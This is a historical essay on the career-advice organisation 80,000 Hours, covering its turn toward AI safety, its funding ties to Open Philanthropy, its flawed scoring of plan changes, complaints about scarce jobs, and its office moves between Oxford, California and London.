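The new priorities led 80,000 Hours to change its career advice at the end of 2017, when it steered its most engaged readers away from consulting and directly into the priority paths. It reasoned that specialized career capital is usually more useful than the flexible kind to someone who already knows which problem to work on. A machine learning doctorate leads to few jobs in global health but many in AI safety, and a good junior job in that field can build skills while doing some good immediately.

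A further reason was urgency. Employers in some priority paths said they would much rather have a suitable recruit now than the same person several years later, which was an argument against spending years in consulting first. Some of 80,000 Hours' evidence for this came from surveys of organisations in the movement. A year later it said that it should have been more sceptical of the answers, partly because respondents had given too little thought to the senior staff time that new recruits take up. It kept the advice but told readers to rely less on the figures.

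The correction reached readers slowly. The staff planned an article for January 2018 and drafted two major ones that year, but published neither draft because Todd lacked time to write. The old page stayed up without a warning for about a year, and EA Forum users criticised it. 80,000 Hours had raised the problem as early as November 2015, in a post asking whether its most engaged readers were giving career capital too much weight.

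80,000 Hours also had to work out who could do technical AI safety research. In early 2018 some leading people in the field told the staff that a candidate should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. The staff used the top ten in their career review but remained unsure which was right. Some people they had advised in 2017 were already following an older, less demanding recommendation. The staff were not confident enough in the new one to tell them to switch, and were reassured that graduate study in machine learning also prepares people for engineering jobs, AI policy and earning to give. They accepted that they should have looked into this before advising anyone. 80,000 Hours then published a guide to machine learning engineering for AI safety in 2018.

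80,000 Hours knew that few graduates met either standard, and it built its services around those who did. It called its best candidates for one-to-one advice "tier 1" applicants. Its typical example was someone who had studied computer science at a university in the world's top 20, had read its AI safety material and wanted to enter a relevant graduate programme. The staff thought the career guide was too basic for such readers and that the podcast suited them better. In 2018 the podcast grew from 4,000 to 15,000 subscribers. People who started an episode heard more than half of it on average, although many episodes ran for two or three hours.

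AI policy was harder to write about than technical research. People already working in the field disagreed about how to describe it in public, and 80,000 Hours later thought it might have put effort into this material too early. It still tried specialist advising in AI policy, and in January 2019 it published a long article on working in the field in the United States.

The way 80,000 Hours measured its success reinforced these priorities. From 2018, it generally gave at least ten points when it had played an important part in someone's successful move into a priority path. All of its plan changes rated 100 were in global catastrophic risks or in "meta" work, such as building effective altruism. That result is to be expected if its ranking of problems is right, but the scores can't be used to test the ranking, because staff used the same ranking to award the points.

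### What moved the organisation

The argument for focusing on AI risk doesn't explain the timing of the change. Bostrom had published a version of that argument in 2003, 14 years before 80,000 Hours put AI at the centre of its advice.

Closeness to FHI explains the early interest better. Toby Ord, whose talk had recruited Todd to Giving What We Can, worked at FHI and was a trustee of 80,000 Hours. Nick Beckstead, another trustee by 2013, had written his doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future and also became a researcher there. In July 2013 the 80,000 Hours blog advertised a job as project manager at FHI. Robert Wiblin, the head of research, recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as further reading in his profile of AI risk, as a repost of the profile shows. But FHI doesn't explain everything, since the emphasis on AI grew fastest after 80,000 Hours moved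 from Oxford to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it was closer to AI companies and to MIRI.

Several 80,000 Hours publications appeared close to events in AI. The appeal to readers in October 2014 came three months after Bostrom's book, and the first career review appeared in the month that OpenAI launched. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The following month, 80,000 Hours used AlphaGo to illustrate its announcement of the AI profile. These events made the subject easier to explain to newcomers and probably made the staff move faster, but the staff were already interested in AI when they interviewed Bostrom in 2013.

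Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving that grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, became the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Its staff had followed AI risk for years before the foundation made it a major priority in 2016. Open Philanthropy dates GiveWell's first recorded conversation with MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, to February 2011. Its first grant to 80,000 Hours, of about $1.1 million, came in 2017, after the career review and the AI profile were public, so the grants can't have started the shift toward AI risk, though they may well have strengthened it. 80,000 Hours had spent only about $1.8 million from its founding to the end of 2017, and a funder of that size matters even if it never asks for anything. Influence also came through personal ties, since Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, had been advising Todd's team since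 before the grants, and Beckstead went to work there.

The dates suggest that a few philosophers persuaded the founders early, that progress in AI made the case look timely, and that Open Philanthropy's money then let 80,000 Hours act on it at a larger scale. It is hard to say how much the advice would have changed without the grants, because the funder and the organisation had been reading the same books and talking to the same people.

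### The 2020 poll and the later return to AI

In November 2019 a writer on the EA Forum described 80,000 Hours as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". Early in 2020 Brenton Mayer, a member of staff, checked how common this impression was. He asked several highly engaged members of the movement how much they thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers compared with other longtermist priorities, then asked his colleagues the same question about their own views. The community members' answers were between two and five times as high as the staff's. They also thought 80,000 Hours wanted about twice as large a share of the movement's labour to go into AI as it actually did.

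The poll was small and informal. It compared only priorities within longtermism, such as AI and pandemics, so it doesn't show that readers overestimated how much the organisation preferred AI to global health. But the respondents knew 80,000 Hours well, and they erred in the same direction. 80,000 Hours accepted that it had given the wrong impression from about 2017 to 2019.

80,000 Hours responded with longer lists of promising problems and careers, including an August 2020 post on ideas beyond the priority paths. It also released a long interview with Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, titled *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Garfinkel supported more work on AI safety but thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given how much money and how many careers they had influenced. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he wrote that he no longer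 found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. In that argument, a system quickly becomes far more capable than anything else and pursues a badly chosen goal. Garfinkel thought AI was more likely to improve gradually, which would give engineers a chance to notice and fix bad behaviour in weaker systems first. He had recorded the interview about a year before its release, so the staff had begun discussing such doubts before the poll.

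80,000 Hours decided against announcing that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because it feared another overcorrection like the one that followed its post on earning to give. Even the milder remedies may have overcorrected. In a July 2022 note on its list of mistakes, it wrote that its recent content seemed more likely to have underemphasised AI, which it considered probably the most pressing problem of the time. A month later it published a new profile of the subject, which Hilton, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, called the organisation's longest and most in-depth.

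In March 2025 80,000 Hours decided to focus its proactive effort on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) argued that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, much sooner than most 80,000 Hours staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was limited time to influence it before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. This case relied on urgency, whereas the 2016 case had relied heavily on how few people worked on the problem. In its announcement on the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that some people would disagree with its view of the timing or the danger, and that others would prefer it to cover many causes regardless of their views on AI.

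The decision affected most of its programmes. According to a review by 80,000 Hours (2025), the website team wrote profiles of AI-enabled power grabs and the misuse of AI, and a new video channel opened with a film about a scenario for AGI's arrival. The job board kept listing roles in global health, climate change and animal welfare, but its staff spent less time on them and relied more on outside evaluators.

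In May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) said it focused on existential-scale problems arising from advanced AI, including power-seeking AI systems, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological risks that AI makes worse. It considered these the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". That month, Koehler (2026) reported that the organisation had grown to 50 staff and was hiring more. In July, 80,000 Hours announced that its job board would concentrate further on AI.

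## Measured results and the move to London, 2017 to 2020

Once 80,000 Hours decided it most wanted people in a few priority paths, its scoring of plan changes no longer fitted its aims. The scale stopped at 10, so someone who became a leading AI policy researcher counted for no more than ten people who took the Giving What We Can pledge. At the end of 2017, staff added ratings of 100 and 1,000. They called the sum of the ratings "impact-adjusted significant plan changes", or IASPC points, and used it as the main measure of their results.

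### How a change of plan became a score

In an appendix to its December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours (2019) explained how it collected and rated plan changes. Staff surveyed readers online and followed up with the people they had advised. When someone credited a change to 80,000 Hours, staff estimated how likely the change was to have happened anyway and how much it increased the person's impact, then rated it 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. For the biggest changes, they interviewed the person, wrote a case study, and asked employers and donors what the change was worth. They spent much less effort on small changes, and in 2018 they skimmed the survey answers for changes that might deserve a 10 and estimated the number of 1s from a random sample.

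They revised the ratings as careers unfolded. Someone who rose from 10 to 100 added 90 points in the year of the revision, and someone who never followed through lost points. The 2018 review by 80,000 Hours gives these counts for 2013 to 2018:

| Rating | Typical change | Number | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taking the Giving What We Can pledge | 1,986 | 1,986 |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with a view to AI safety research | 133 | 1,330 |
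| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at FHI or OpenAI | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | Like a change rated 100, with about ten times the impact | 1 | 1,000 |

These add up to 6,316 points. 80,000 Hours' own total was 5,981, because some people appear under two ratings and staff deducted points for changes that failed or did harm. At most 21 people supplied nearly half of the points. Staff thought this understated the differences between people. With the weights they considered more accurate (0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000), the same 21 entries supply about 70% of the points.

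The total was volatile because it depended on so few people. 80,000 Hours recorded 2,211 new points in 2017 and 1,713 in 2018, when its target was 2,200. The total fell mainly because 2017 had included the only change ever rated 1,000. Without that change, it would have grown by about 30%. The number of changes rated 100 rose from two to ten, mainly because of work in earlier years.

### What 100 points cost

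80,000 Hours estimated that 100 points took $45,000 and 0.45 years of staff time. But the rounded totals in the same review, $3.2 million and 6,000 points, imply about $53,000. The $45,000 figure probably comes from dividing by the total under the revised weights, 7,187 points, while the 0.45 staff years fit the original total. The review also treated 100 points as equal to one change rated 100. Under the revised weights, such a change is worth 150 points, so it would cost about $68,000.

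80,000 Hours thought staff time was its largest cost, since its staff could have done other useful work. It guessed that the median change rated 100 led to at least one extra year of work on a top problem, about as valuable as a year of its own staff's time. Compared with 0.45 staff years, that is a return of a little over two to one. When asked what it was worth to get someone into such a job several years sooner, donors and researchers typically said $1 million to $3 million in donations, or roughly 20 to 55 times the financial cost. This ratio is so much higher partly because it ignores what the staff could have done elsewhere.

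Even the two-to-one estimate depends on whose time is included. The organisation's 27 staff years exclude interns, volunteers, freelancers and a share of CEA's central staff. Including them brings the total to about 46 years and lowers the return to about 1.3 to one, although an intern's year would probably have been worth less elsewhere than a staff member's. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out future plan changes due to past work, which 80,000 Hours expected to yield about 1,000 points a year even if it cut back drastically.

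### Two moves into AI policy

One of the changes rated 100 was made by Cullen, a Harvard law student already interested in effective altruism. Cullen had been choosing between a job at a corporate law firm, with much of the salary going to charity, and legal work on prisons or the environment. In 2017 they applied for one-to-one advice, and Peter McIntyre suggested AI policy and introduced them to people in the field. That led to an internship and then a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI, part of FHI. Cullen estimated a less than 5% chance that they would have been on this path without 80,000 Hours. The organization thought that was probably too low, but agreed that the change would have been unlikely without its help.

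Michael Page, a lawyer who was earning to give, had discovered effective altruism through the press coverage that Todd later regretted. An 80,000 Hours article on "talent gaps", shortages of people with the skills organisations needed, persuaded him to work on the problems directly. He became a manager at CEA, then advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and later joined CSET, a new think tank on AI policy. Page estimated that he had moved into direct work two years sooner because of 80,000 Hours.

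80,000 Hours cautioned that in such stories other people had also helped, some of the changes might have happened anyway, and many people would have reached the same job later. It typically reduced its estimates to allow for this, sometimes by less than 20% and sometimes by more than 80%. It thought the cases were convincing when taken together. A larger group reduces the effect of chance errors, but it doesn't help if most people exaggerate in the same direction, as they may when they are grateful to an adviser.

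Counterfactual impact also has a flaw as a way of sharing credit, which 80,000 Hours illustrated with an invented example. In it, one group spends 49 hours helping Sally to change career, another spends one hour, and she needs both. Each group can claim the full value of the change, because it would not have happened without that group's help. If either group's help would have been enough, neither can claim anything. 80,000 Hours had found no better method. The problem affected many of the largest changes, because people often made them with help from friends, events and other organisations in the movement. Among 13 people with changes rated 100, five named one-to-one advice as the most important cause, four named talking to someone in the community, and only two named the website.

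A reader called Jan had pointed out another gap a year earlier, in the comments under *80,000 Hours annual review released*. He asked why, if effective altruist organisations had several good applicants for each job, 80,000 Hours did not count only the difference between the person it had helped and the next best candidate. 80,000 Hours had once used this replaceability argument against charity work. Todd answered that these employers were short of talent, and that in a recent survey they had valued extra staff highly even after allowing for replacement. 80,000 Hours repeated the survey in 2018 and got similar answers, but its own staff came to doubt such estimates.

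### Cotra's follow-up

Open Philanthropy had awarded 80,000 Hours $4.8 million over two years, so it had good reason to check the claims. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst there, went back to some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for it than the review had claimed. She estimated that the review had overstated the impact of the recorded changes by a factor of two.

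80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found in 2019. It concluded that it had been too quick to believe it had changed the long-term direction of someone's career, especially when the person already had ties to effective altruism and might have changed course through friends there. Five career changes it had rated 100 or more did not meet its new standard. It did not say which five, so it is unclear whether Cullen's or Page's was among them.

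If the impact was half as large, 80,000 Hours' own estimate of a little over two to one would fall to about break-even. The donors' figures would still be well above break-even, but they had the same weakness as the original case studies, because they assigned a value to a career change without establishing who had caused it.

The review of the system found other errors. When 80,000 Hours claimed to have brought someone into a field sooner, it had not properly allowed for the skills and contacts the person would have gained by entering later. Two more years as a lawyer, for example, might have made someone better at policy work. Its estimates of what its own staff could have done elsewhere were also confused, which probably made it look more cost-effective than it was. Many donors had not found the points useful.

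In 2019 the organisation spent about one person-year on two replacement systems. The first applied explicit criteria to a wide range of changes, so that different staff would give the same change the same rating and donors could see why. The second investigated the few "top plan changes" that accounted for most of the expected value. Staff now wanted stronger evidence before accepting a person's claim that 80,000 Hours had changed their direction, and they began work on a case-study template with questions about other influences. The second system still relied heavily on judgement, and staff suspected that the two together missed a substantial part of the organisation's impact.

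### Fewer changes after 2017

In its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours reported 188 plan changes under the new criteria. It also added twelve top plan changes and removed one that no longer qualified, for a net gain of 11. These figures are not comparable with the old points, but the new evaluation allowed staff to compare years. They concluded that 2018 and 2019 had each produced fewer plan changes than 2017, despite a higher budget. Todd also lowered his estimate of plan changes per staff member for 2018 and 2019 by 20%, and raised his estimate for 2016 and 2017.

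The organisation's leading explanation was that its audience had grown so fast between 2015 and 2017 that it reached many people who were ready to change, which it could do only once. In the oral history by 80,000 Hours, Todd put more of the blame on a loss of focus. After the career guide succeeded, a small team had brought back one-to-one advice and added a podcast, headhunting and a job board. He still thought the podcast had been worthwhile, but he regretted splitting the advisers to start headhunting on a rough guess that it might be twice as good. The two explanations are compatible, and website visitor numbers, which levelled off at about 1.6 million in 2017, are consistent with both.

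The effective altruism survey, which a separate team ran, provides independent evidence of the organisation's reach. 80,000 Hours reported that 25% of people who got involved in effective altruism in 2018 had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours, more than through any other source and up from 9% of those who joined in 2016. It was also the most common answer when the survey asked what had led people to get involved, which suggests that its influence went beyond a chance first encounter with a popular website. In a smaller survey of the movement's leaders, only two out of 29 said that 80,000 Hours had helped to get them involved, though many of them had probably joined before it had much of an audience.

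These surveys cover how people enter effective altruism, and most people who join the movement don't go on to work on AI safety. The evidence on how people make that further move comes mainly from 80,000 Hours' own case studies. One is about Zac Kenton, a doctoral student in theoretical physics who discovered effective altruism through the career guide and decided to switch to AI safety. After his doctorate he worked as a data scientist, and an adviser introduced him to safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. By the end of 2018 he had a postdoctoral position in AI safety at Oxford. 80,000 Hours recorded fewer moves into technical AI research that year, and attributed the fall to having raised its standard for recommending the field.

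### Too few jobs for the readers

The points gave very little information about readers who tried and failed to get the recommended jobs. Staff began counting harmful plan changes only in 2018 and had recorded five by the end of that year.

That year an EA Forum user complained that the careers 80,000 Hours recommended were so competitive that most people who followed its advice would end up on their backup plans, and that the site had almost no concrete advice about those. Many of the user's friends felt demoralised and hopeless after reading it. Another commenter pointed out that CEA advised local group leaders to send newcomers to 80,000 Hours, so almost everyone was being sent to a site that increasingly catered to a few specialists.

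The staff apologised for out-of-date pages but defended the narrower focus. They said the problems they ranked highest needed a few people with particular expertise, and that other organisations already offered general career advice. They also said that people didn't need to be among the best students at Oxford to get a useful job in government. As for morale, 80,000 Hours noted that people who answered its impact survey overwhelmingly found its content motivating. This is weak evidence, because readers who had given up on the site were unlikely to fill in the survey.

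The complaints grew in early 2019, after another forum post described how hard it was to get hired by effective altruist organisations. The writer had heard that the movement had "talent gaps" and had assumed that a capable person would find a job fairly easily. But the organisations lacked particular skills, and an employer can need a good research manager while turning away hundreds of talented graduates. 80,000 Hours had tried to correct the misunderstanding in November 2018, when it was already widespread. The same campaign had included the article that helped Michael Page move out of law, but it seems to have misled many people with less experience.

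A writer who was about to join the staff gave the fullest reply. She wrote that 80,000 Hours knew effective altruist organisations better than other employers, so its advice featured their vacancies more often, even when a job elsewhere would do more good. She urged readers to rank the options open to them personally instead of looking for the best careers in general. This is a good answer to people who felt like failures for missing a job that someone else had ranked highest. But readers need to know their chances of getting each job to rank their own options, and the 2018 complaint had been partly about the lack of that information.

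80,000 Hours accepted that it should have written and talked more about jobs outside the movement. It recorded podcast episodes on the subject and expanded its job board, almost entirely with vacancies outside the movement. In April 2020 it published a post about the services it did not intend to provide. It thought that publishing the post earlier might have encouraged other groups to fill the gaps sooner.

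### To California and back

80,000 Hours also had too few advisers for the readers it wanted to serve. In 2018, 3,800 people joined the waiting list for one-to-one advice, and staff advised about 220. The organisation planned to double its team to 25 within three years. Better hiring had also been the main reason it moved from Oxford to California in 2016.

*The SF Bay Area*, a page on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people interested in AI risk, dates the announcement of that move to May 2016 and its completion to October. In the oral history by 80,000 Hours, Todd said that after Y Combinator the team "drank the Kool Aid a bit" and wanted to be where the most ambitious people were. The Bay Area was also becoming the main hub of effective altruism. Wiblin remembered the size of the labour market as the strongest argument. An employer in America could recruit from 330 million people,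 but one in Britain would soon be limited to about 65 million because the country had voted to leave the European Union. He may have combined two periods, because the referendum took place in June, a month after the announcement.

The team hired only one American in California, Howie Lempel, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and it seriously considered several British candidates. Todd thought this was partly bad luck. He also thought that about as many committed effective altruists were willing to move to London as to San Francisco, and that the team knew far more people in Britain. Contact with Silicon Valley entrepreneurs faded after Y Combinator. Several staff missed home, and Todd missed having friends who did not work in effective altruism.

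In 2018 the team nearly signed a five-year lease on an office in San Francisco. Lempel asked Todd whether they should consider moving back instead. They polled the staff and looked again at where recent candidates would have preferred to live. They found that California had no clear advantage for hiring and that most of the team would rather be in London.

They also considered an office in each city and decided against it. 80,000 Hours later said this was a major factor in the decision to leave, because it forced a choice between the two. They probably rejected the idea because of their experience in 2016, when staff worked in different places and thought this made it harder to keep to one set of priorities and to train a new colleague. If they had settled the question earlier in 2018, Todd would have saved much of the time he spent looking for an office in San Francisco, perhaps enough to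 publish several of the articles that readers were waiting for.

The organisation moved to London in 2019. It was in a new office within about three months of starting to look, and the move took perhaps 200 hours of Todd's time. He later said that spending one to three months a year in California would have brought many of the same benefits with almost none of the drawbacks, although he thought that hiring Lempel, who later became chief executive, might alone have justified the move. Even after the move, 80,000 Hours missed its hiring target in 2020, adding the equivalent of about one full-time staff member instead of 2.5.
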